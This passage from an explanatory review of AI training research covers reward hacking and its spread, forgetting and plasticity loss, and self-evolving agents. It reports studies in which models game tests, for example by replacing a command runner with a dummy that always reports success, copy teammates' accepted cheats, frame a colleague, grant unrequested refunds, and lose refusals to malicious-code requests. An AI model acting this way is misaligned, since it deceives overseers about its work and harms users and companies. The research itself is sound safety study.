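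Other documents, which linked cheating with consequentialism (the view that only results make an act right or wrong), did work, and the model gave more consequentialist answers after it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. If so, asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict how further training will change it.

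### Replications and failures to replicate

Jose and Stastny also repeated the basic experiment with instructions that included hints about the shortcuts. Misalignment rose as cheating rapidly increased, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. An inoculating instruction kept misalignment close to the level of models that had not learned to cheat.

Other teams had less success, as the table shows.

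| Study | Model | How it learned of the shortcuts | Effect on unrelated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Documents or instructions | Worse on all evaluations |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | Clearly worse |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents or instructions | Inconsistent |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | Its own discovery | More deception, but no broad misalignment |
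| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Its own discovery | Almost none |

Even a single model could be very inconsistent. After learning the shortcuts from documents, the smaller Olmo model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials in one training run and 39% in another. Yet it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 3.5% of Betley and colleagues' general questions. Inoculation brought no clear benefit in this study. The researchers also found that automatic judges had mislabelled confused or garbled answers as malicious, so they switched to a stricter judge.

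Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range of coding tasks and never told the models that shortcuts existed. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In some tasks it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. It cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but its scores on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations stayed near zero. The researchers then told the models during training that cheating was evil and they must never do it. According to the character explanation, learning to cheat anyway should have made the spread worse, but it had almost no effect.

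Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that these models may have learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. Based on the table, shortcuts a model discovers for itself may also have weaker side effects than shortcuts described to it. But the studies used different models, and GPT-OSS 120b showed little misalignment even when Golechha and colleagues described the shortcuts in its instructions. The model may matter more than the source of the shortcuts, though both models in Yudelson and Ivanov's study did become misaligned when they imitated bad examples.

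Published results may also exaggerate the effect. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce it through reinforcement learning had failed and so were never published.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

A model can pass almost every standard question and still misbehave when part of a request resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

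Inoculation can leave a similar gap. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. It later behaved well without the instruction. When the researchers restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had been trained on its own answers, and to 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. In other experiments, even harmless or opposite instructions brought out the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had already found, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, that a model they inoculated against the effects of insecure code became misaligned again when its instructions mentioned writing code.

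These were small fine-tuning experiments that did not test full reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues also found less hidden misalignment when the training data included the model's reasoning, as Anthropic's data did. Still, a fixed set of questions can miss this kind of behavioural drift, as it can with the chatbot that misbehaved only with susceptible users.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

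In the examples so far, cheating spread because training changed a model's weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied agents whose weights stayed fixed. He ran 17 preregistered experiments, recording the design and main predictions of each before running it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

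Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with a faulty test. Agents were told not to special-case the test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submitted code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

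| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 4% and 94% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those agents worked in live teams, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. The 44% starting rate is high, probably because agents had read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68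 lone agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, and that the cheat shows agents a method that works when every correct solution fails. Both seem to play a part. Changing the label on identical code made a large difference to how often agents cheated, but about a third cheated even when a reviewer had rejected the example, which left only the method to learn from.

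Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread further. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

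The planted cheat can't explain all of this cheating. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Many of the others may have cheated because they had seen honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. On a second problem, no agent in the networks copied the cheat.

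Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Changed weights and changed context

The two kinds of spread need different repairs. A model that learns to cheat through training keeps the habit in every new conversation, so its developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier checkpoint. Vaid's agents changed only because of what they had read, and most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within a conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. After the handover, the figures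 were 39% and 32%.

Deleting the record or starting over may therefore stop the second kind, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat prevents copying. A change in context could also end up in a model's weights if a developer later trained the model on the team's accepted work.

Testing an agent alone would miss much of the problem, as well as differences between models. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

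### Were the experiments built to invite cheating?

These studies largely created the conditions for cheating. Anthropic told its model about the shortcuts, Jose and Stastny used tests that correct code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. None of the studies can show how often ordinary training or teamwork leads to cheating.

These experiments are stronger evidence about what happens after cheating begins. Vaid's comparison groups faced the same faulty tests and the same rule, so temptation alone can't explain why one accepted cheat had such a large effect. Every agent could also report the fault instead of cheating. Jose and Stastny's models trained with the same hints, and misalignment rose only in the runs where they learned to cheat.

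Models also learn to cheat without such help. The o3-mini model learned to alter its tests because a grader missed the changes, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their own shortcuts. But wider misalignment was mild or absent in these cases. The evidence that models learn to cheat without help is therefore stronger than the evidence that cheating makes them more broadly misaligned, at least for the models in these studies.

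Cheating can also spread between agents when nobody has planted it. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described 100 Gemini agents that were working on 71 mathematical conjectures and sharing their results in a library. The program that checked their proofs was lightweight. The technology site tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in it, and that fake solutions to all the remaining problems followed within 27 minutes. Without prompting from a person, other agents examined the fakes, refused to take part and complained, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop the spread.

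## Neural networks trained on task after task: forgetting and loss of the ability to learn

X's ranker, Composer and GPT-4o are all neural networks, and continued training can damage a neural network even when every label and reward is correct. The network may get worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also become less able to learn new things, which they call loss of plasticity. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

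### Thousands of equally hard tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured plasticity by giving a network a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new images. Because the tasks are equally hard, falling scores mean the network is learning less well.

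The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023) had earlier reported a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

Another experiment compared an experienced network with new ones. A larger network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, always training on images of every kind introduced so far. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The experienced network did better at first, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it began to lose this advantage, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate than the new network. Forgetting can't explain the gap, since the experienced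 network kept seeing the old images.

### The ant that could no longer walk

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, rewarding it mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million time steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, by up to a factor of 100, so it had to learn a new way of walking. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The ant did well until the first friction change, then did worse and worse. Better settings for the optimizer, the part of the method that sizes each weight update, reduced the decline but did not stop it.

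The ant also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. The network's data still changes when the friction is constant, because the ant's behaviour determines what it experiences. Both problems contributed, since the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

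Continued learning kept the rod upright in Behdin and colleagues' 250,000-step pendulum simulation, but the ant experiment shows that it can fail if it goes on long enough.

### Dead units, large weights and repetitive features

A network on its 2,000th task differs from a new one only in its weights, so something in the weights must cause the decline in its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied this decline.

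Some units had stopped responding. A typical unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If the total is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect its output, so training doesn't change them. In a related series of tasks with handwritten digits, up to 25% of units had stopped responding in this way after 800 tasks.

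The average size of the weights had also grown. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and insensitive in others. A training step small enough to avoid overshooting in the sensitive directions is then too small to make much progress in the rest.

The units had also become more alike. The effective rank of a layer measures how many independent features its units provide. It is 3 if three features contribute equally, but about 1.1 if one accounts for 98% and the other two for 1% each. In the second case, the layer starts the next task with nearly a single feature.

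These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made it worse without worsening any of the three measures. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causes as not clearly identified. In the paper's tests of PPO, the amount of randomness in the policy significantly affected how much plasticity the network lost.

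### Resetting a few little-used units

New networks have small, random, varied weights. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of that condition during training. It tracks the usefulness u of each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

This is the navigation app's running estimate with a step size of 0.01. A unit whose output is 2 and whose outgoing weights add up to 3 contributes 6, while one with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 contributes 0.02. The algorithm occasionally resets the least useful unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers. It then protects the unit for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be the next one reset. In the 100-kinds experiment, it reset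 about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

With this change, the image network kept its plasticity over 5,000 tasks. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than a fresh network's, but on the last task it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. The gap in the 100-kinds experiment disappeared, and the ant on the fixed floor kept improving.

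A simpler remedy, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, also worked well on the image pairs. In the ant experiments, the penalty had to be so strong that the ant got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Continual backpropagation needed a mild version of the same penalty there, and its results depended on how often it replaced units. Continual backpropagation also does nothing about forgetting. It measures a unit's usefulness on current data, so it may reset one that an old task still needs.

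### One weight, two tasks

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where the error on A is 0. Training on B then moves w to −1, which raises the error on A to 4. The network could still relearn A just as easily, so it has not lost plasticity, the ability to learn.

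Now add a penalty k(w − 1)² for moving away from the old value while training on B. The total is smallest when

w = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

| Penalty strength k | Final w | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

A stronger penalty preserves performance on the old task but worsens it on the new one, and no value of w fits both tasks. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma.

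A larger network has more ways to fit both tasks. If we add a weight v that does not affect task A, and task B requires w + v = −1, then w = 1 and v = −2 satisfy both tasks. But ordinary training on B, starting from w = 1 and v = 0, changes both weights equally and ends at w = 0 and v = −1, which raises the error on A to 1. Penalizing changes to w alone leads training to w = 1 and v = −2 instead.

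*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which applies this idea to every weight. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the strength for weight i as λFᵢ/2, where λ sets the overall strength and Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters to the network's predictions on the old task. In the example, F is large for w and zero for v.

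### What the remedies cost

Replay means mixing examples of A into the training on B, which also leads to w = 1 and v = −2. It requires keeping old data, which privacy rules may forbid, and training on that data again takes computing time. In *SuRe* (2025), simple replay consistently beat elastic weight consolidation on two sets of language tasks.

A language model can generate its own replay data. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that this nearly eliminated forgetting unless the model was already close to the limit of what it could store. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the generated examples were too alike to make much difference. Developers who have the original data can combine it with generated examples, as the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes for its adaptation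 of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model.

Methods that penalise changes to important weights don't need to store old data. But estimating the importance of every weight in a large model takes too much computation to be practical, according to *FOREVER* (2026), and the survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) says the penalties are also hard to tune.

Methods with separate modules freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task, like training only v, so the model keeps growing. *From Weights to Features* (2026) tested one such method, O-LoRA, which scored higher than the penalties in all three of the paper's comparisons. In *SuRe*, simple replay beat O-LoRA, so the ranking depends on the test.

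A penalty can also apply to what the model does instead of to its weights. The usual measure of distance between a new policy π and an old one π₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single request is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

added up over the possible responses y. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus c times this distance. In the ideal case, this is the training rule from the GPT-4o example, with β equal to 1/c. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and a correct answer earns 1. With c = 0.5, its accuracy rises to 83%, but with c = 2 it rises only to 52%. This penalty therefore involves the same compromise as the one on w.

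### Does learning from one's own answers protect old skills?

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on responses from another source, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained several open models both ways on one task and tested them on others, including maths and safety. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

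| New task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on the task | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern and attributed it to how far training moves the model from its starting policy. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives one 30% of the time, the other 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If it drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, it gives them 75% and 25% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy. If it instead learns from a teacher whose examples always use the rarer answer, it gives that answer every time.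 It is still always correct, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training arrives at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

They tested the explanation on a small network that first learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58% in the small network. The best evidence for the explanation is that supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the protection doesn't come from rewards as such.

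Chen and colleagues found that it comes mainly from on-policy data, not the KL penalty. Removing the penalty hardly changed most results, and even supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass. Correct examples from elsewhere may do harm because the model learns their style as well as their answers. In the simple mathematical model of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), fitting a teacher's style is enough to disturb earlier predictions.

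But Chen and colleagues found that the link between distance on the new task and forgetting did not always hold, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that this distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. In that study of a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

### Contrary results

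Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that earlier studies made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Developers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task. In one of the earlier comparisons, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but reduced the loss of old abilities by 9.27 points. In the table's general-knowledge case, where Llama had lost the most, supervised fine-tuning with other settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting.

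On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own outputs, still had an advantage in one of their three main tests, on bar exam questions. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old abilities, the on-policy method gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for ordinary supervised training. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates, but badly chosen settings could make the model forget with this method too. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried dozens of settings for both methods and still found a gap, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. Marek and colleagues also found that low learning rates require many more training steps, which is the same step-size trade-off as in the navigation app example.

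Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a lot. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and reading financial charts. They measured its accuracy on each task just after it learned that task and again at the end of training. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, it fell less, from 70.1% to 55.9%.

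Luo and colleagues criticise the usual KL penalty because it measures how much the model's behaviour changes on the new task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. They proved that if rewards range from 0 to 1, responses have at most H tokens and the average divergence per token on an old task is D, performance on that task can change by at most √(HD/2). If D = 0.02, this limit is 10 percentage points for a one-token answer and 100 points for a 100-token answer, so the bound is uninformative for long responses unless D is tiny.

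Their own method protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, without storing old data. Its score fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

How much a model forgets also depends on the model and the tasks. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) found that the advantage of reinforcement learning can weaken when tasks differ sharply, and that forgetting was concentrated at particular stages. For robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that on-policy learning prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and small add-on modules. On-policy data therefore reduces the risk of forgetting but does not guarantee that a model will keep its old abilities. Developers still have to test those abilities, including refusing harmful requests, which some agents have stopped doing even after training on their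 own output.

### From small networks to large language models

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested smaller language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

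Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The larger models first got better at it because the other languages helped. Many of the changes were only a few per cent or less. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so plasticity can be lost without abrupt changes of task.

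The number of language blocks before the decline grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so a model ten times as large gets through about 6.7 times as many blocks before it declines. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This fits an independent result from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion. But the formula was fitted to models of up to 314 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

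The suspected causes explain the loss of plasticity in language models less well. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer became nearly inactive. But a smaller model lost more plasticity while its share of inactive units stopped rising, and in another the weights shrank during part of the decline in plasticity. Resetting inactive units, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test, may therefore not be enough for language models.

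Plasticity loss also builds up slowly. Training on each pair of ImageNet objects took 3,000 weight updates, so 2,000 pairs took 6 million. If each of Composer's five-hour cycles makes one update, a year of cycles would make about 1,750, though each update uses far more data. Dohare and colleagues expect their remedy to help little when developers fine-tune a model on only a few tasks. Forgetting can begin early in a single round of fine-tuning, so it is the more immediate problem for today's language models.

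## Agents that learn from their own stored experience

Training changes a network's weights, but an agent can also learn while its weights stay frozen. It keeps a record of what it has tried and how well each attempt went, then reads the relevant parts before its next task. This needs no training run, so the agent's behaviour can change at the next request, and there may be no new checkpoint to test.

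### Learning with frozen weights

After a task, the agent condenses the attempt and the feedback into a short note and adds it to its memory. When a new request x arrives, a search picks out the most similar notes, M(x), and the model reads them along with the request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the answer y as

y = π([x; M(x)]).

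The model π stays the same while the memory grows, so the same request can get a different answer next month. Vaid's agents changed in a similar way when they read a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, but here the agent reads a record of its own past, which it keeps between sessions.

### How a service agent learned to give refunds

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what they call misevolution, in which an agent's own learning makes it harmful in ways nobody intended. In one test, a customer-service agent had a memory listing each action's success rate, meaning how often it had earned a rating of at least 90 out of 100. Refunds had a success rate of 99.5%, compared with 2% for explanations of company policy. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order and cited the success rate as its reason.

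The researchers had written that memory by hand. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with a language model playing the customers, to see whether an agent would build a similar memory itself. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

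A made-up example shows how one rating could have such an effect. Suppose the agent has explained the policy 50 times and earned a high rating 30 times, a success rate of 60%. Its first refund then earns a high rating, giving refunds a success rate of 100%. If the agent always picks the action with the best record, it will now give refunds every time. Customers rarely rate refunds badly, so the rate stays high and the agent never goes back to explaining the policy. One success would have changed the navigation app's running estimate less, raising it from 50% to only 55% with a step size of 0.1.

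The customer's rating is a proxy that leaves out the cost to the company. But the evidence for the sudden change comes from one model in one scenario, with only ten test requests at a time. It is also unclear how the simulated customers rated refunds, because the scoring instructions printed in the paper are for a different case, in which only a salesperson who lies about a drone gets a high score.

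### Forty cases with a misleading record

For a broader comparison, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Claude told a user with a chest wound to call an ambulance, reasoning that the low ratings for that advice probably came from minor complaints.

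None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without the memory, so the memory clearly affected their behaviour. But the customer-service prompt also defined success as a rating of 90 or more, so an agent that chased ratings was partly following instructions. The cases show that models can follow a misleading record against someone's interests, but not how often real records are that misleading.

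Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own. For each model, human reviewers counted nearly the same number of unsafe answers as Gemini did, so the choice of judge is a smaller weakness than the choice of cases.

Newer models have since replaced all seven. In February 2026 the same laboratory used the same design to test 11 more recent models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers four of these models gave without and with the memory.

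| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |

Claude's result shows that a model can read such a record without following it. GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in 25 cases and the older GPT-5 in only 14, so newer models are not always safer. In sales, every model except Claude gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of cases even without the memory, so the memory explains only part of the problem there. Each field has ten cases, so a single case changes the field's unsafe rate by ten percentage points.

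### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The 40 cases used records that favoured bad answers, but Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, that had learned only from ordinary programming problems. After three rounds of practice, it solved 60% of the problems in a test, up from 46%. The researchers then asked it to write malicious software. It refused 99.4% of these requests without its memory but only 54.4% with it. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% of attempts, and the remaining quarter of attempts with memory counted as neither refusals nor successes.

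A weakness of this comparison is that the agent's instructions also differed. Without memory they were a single sentence, while with memory they were long and encouraged the agent to learn from past successes. The extra length might have weakened the agent's caution, regardless of what the notes contained.

Zhao and colleagues tested that explanation. They let agents gather experience from harmless web tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful ones. In a control condition, they removed the notes and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount.

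| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the increase. This is the best-controlled evidence that harmless experience can make an agent less safe. The increases are much smaller than the coding agent's loss of refusals, though the tests and models differ.

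The researchers then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes responsible explained how to complete tasks but not when to stop. In 18% to 39% of the household-task cases, the notes had instead corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent's earlier responses in these cases had been safe only because formatting errors kept it from completing the task.

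When Zhao and colleagues also stored notes about harmful tasks that the agent had refused, its safety declined much less, but it completed fewer harmless tasks because it imitated refusals as readily as it had imitated successes.

### Self-training, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested models trained by Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and updates its weights by learning from solving them. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.8% to 74.4% on a mathematics test, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. When the researchers repeated the training and tested safety every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, whereas the refund agent had changed suddenly. The training problems contained nothing harmful, so the decline resembles catastrophic forgetting.

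A model can also change its weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights by writing code. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems, but it withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions. Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

Agents can also save the small programs they write and reuse them as tools. A tool that is safe for one job may be unsafe for another. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, Shao and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in the second task 65.5% of the time. In about half of these cases the saved tool was faulty. In the others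 the tool was sound, but the agent left out a safety check. An agent that wrote a new tool for every task could make the same mistakes, so reuse is not the only cause.

Tools from the internet were even riskier. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

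Finally, an agent can change its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. A program called AFlow searched for a better workflow for coding problems and chose one that writes three answers and picks the best. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed but more harmful answer.

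Simple probability could explain most of this drop. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three are refusals only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. A selection step that always chose a program over a refusal would therefore produce nearly the observed refusal rate. This is only a rough check, because three attempts at the same request are not independent. But it shows how a workflow can become less safe even though the model is unchanged.

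### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. For self-training, they trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of safety examples. For the other kinds, they added a sentence or two to the agent's instructions, for example telling it that memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
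|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by self-training | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of the coding agent | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory in the 40 cases | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered 72% of a small loss, while the added instructions recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. The memory reminder did not make the coding agent less useful, as the agent still solved 60% of its programming problems.

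Warnings worked better against malicious code from the internet. In the 2025 study, asking the most cautious model to check for danger raised its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%. In the 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues, a warning cut the share of malicious projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 86% to 3%, though it barely affected some other models. The memory reminder remained unreliable, stopping GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but none of those in customer service. One possible reason for the difference is that a careful reader can find signs of danger in malicious code, while a list of past ratings can be a bad guide even when it is entirely accurate.

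Another approach is to correct the memory. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filled agents' memories with a mixture of sound and misleading notes and tested the agents over three rounds. By the third round, Qwen3-235B gave misleading or unsafe advice in 76.9% of question-and-answer cases. Safety guidelines cut this to 45.4%, and adding a tool for correcting its notes cut it to 16.7%. When simulated users rewarded risky advice, the rate with the tool was 26.9%. The tool helped much less in tasks that required several actions.

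The rate was 76.9% in both the first and third rounds, so the planted notes caused most of the damage here, rather than any learning during the test. An AI judge produced the verdicts. The researchers report that it was 96.2% accurate on 50 responses, which is impossible with one verdict per response because each verdict would count for 2%.

### Looser habits in a personal agent's files

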